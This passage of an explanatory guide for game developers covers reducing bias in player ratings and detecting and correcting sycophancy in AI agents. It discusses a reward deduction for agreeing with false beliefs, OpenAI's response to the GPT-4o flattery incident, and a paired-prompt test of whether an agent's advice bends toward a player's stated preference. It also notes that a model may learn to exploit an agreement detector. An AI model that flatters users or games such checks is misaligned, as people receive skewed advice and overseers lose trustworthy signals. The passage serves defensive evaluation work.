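Having a neutral party ask for the rating is the remedy researchers have tested most directly. It made a large difference in the small 1999 experiments and some difference with the smart speaker, but none in the large replication. It takes a game developer almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

Muchnik and colleagues' experiment gives developers good reason to hide vote totals until a player has voted, because players cannot follow a total they cannot see. But the experiment changed a visible score rather than hiding it, so it does not show how much more accurate votes would be with totals hidden. Teammates could also still announce their verdicts in chat. A developer could test the effect of hiding totals by comparing ratings from teams that see them with ratings from teams that don't.

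The argument for private ratings and delayed publication is plausible and rests on incentives. A player can't punish a rater whose identity stays secret, or give a low score in return for one that appears only after both sides have rated. Regular opponents could still take revenge in the next match, so it is safer to publish only averages over many raters. Even with delayed publication, the game should collect each score during play to limit outcome bias. Privacy also lets a spiteful player give unfair scores without anyone noticing, so the server should keep a rater ID that other players cannot see.

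For flattery, Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward. It subtracts a fixed amount from every reply that agrees with a false belief:

deduction = λ × log(M(agree) / M(correct))

The deduction applies only when the result is positive. It is the smallest change to the trained model that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. In the example with a 55% preference, the deduction is 0.20, which equals the lead that the raters' bias created. The researchers proved this mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several replies. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which is harder in a strategy game than in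 a quiz.

Developers can test for flattery before release without changing the reward. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. These commitments are sensible, but OpenAI's account does not show that the new tests would have caught the April update.

A developer of a strategy game could build a similar test from saved positions. The agent would advise a player on each position twice, once after the player says they want to attack and once after they say they want to wait. If the agent recommends attacking 80% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second, the player's opinion has shifted its advice by 45 percentage points. Some shift is reasonable, since a player may know something the agent doesn't. But if the previous version shifted by only 20 points, the latest round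 of training has probably taught the agent to defer more. Playing the positions forward in a simulator would then help show whether the players it agreed with were right.
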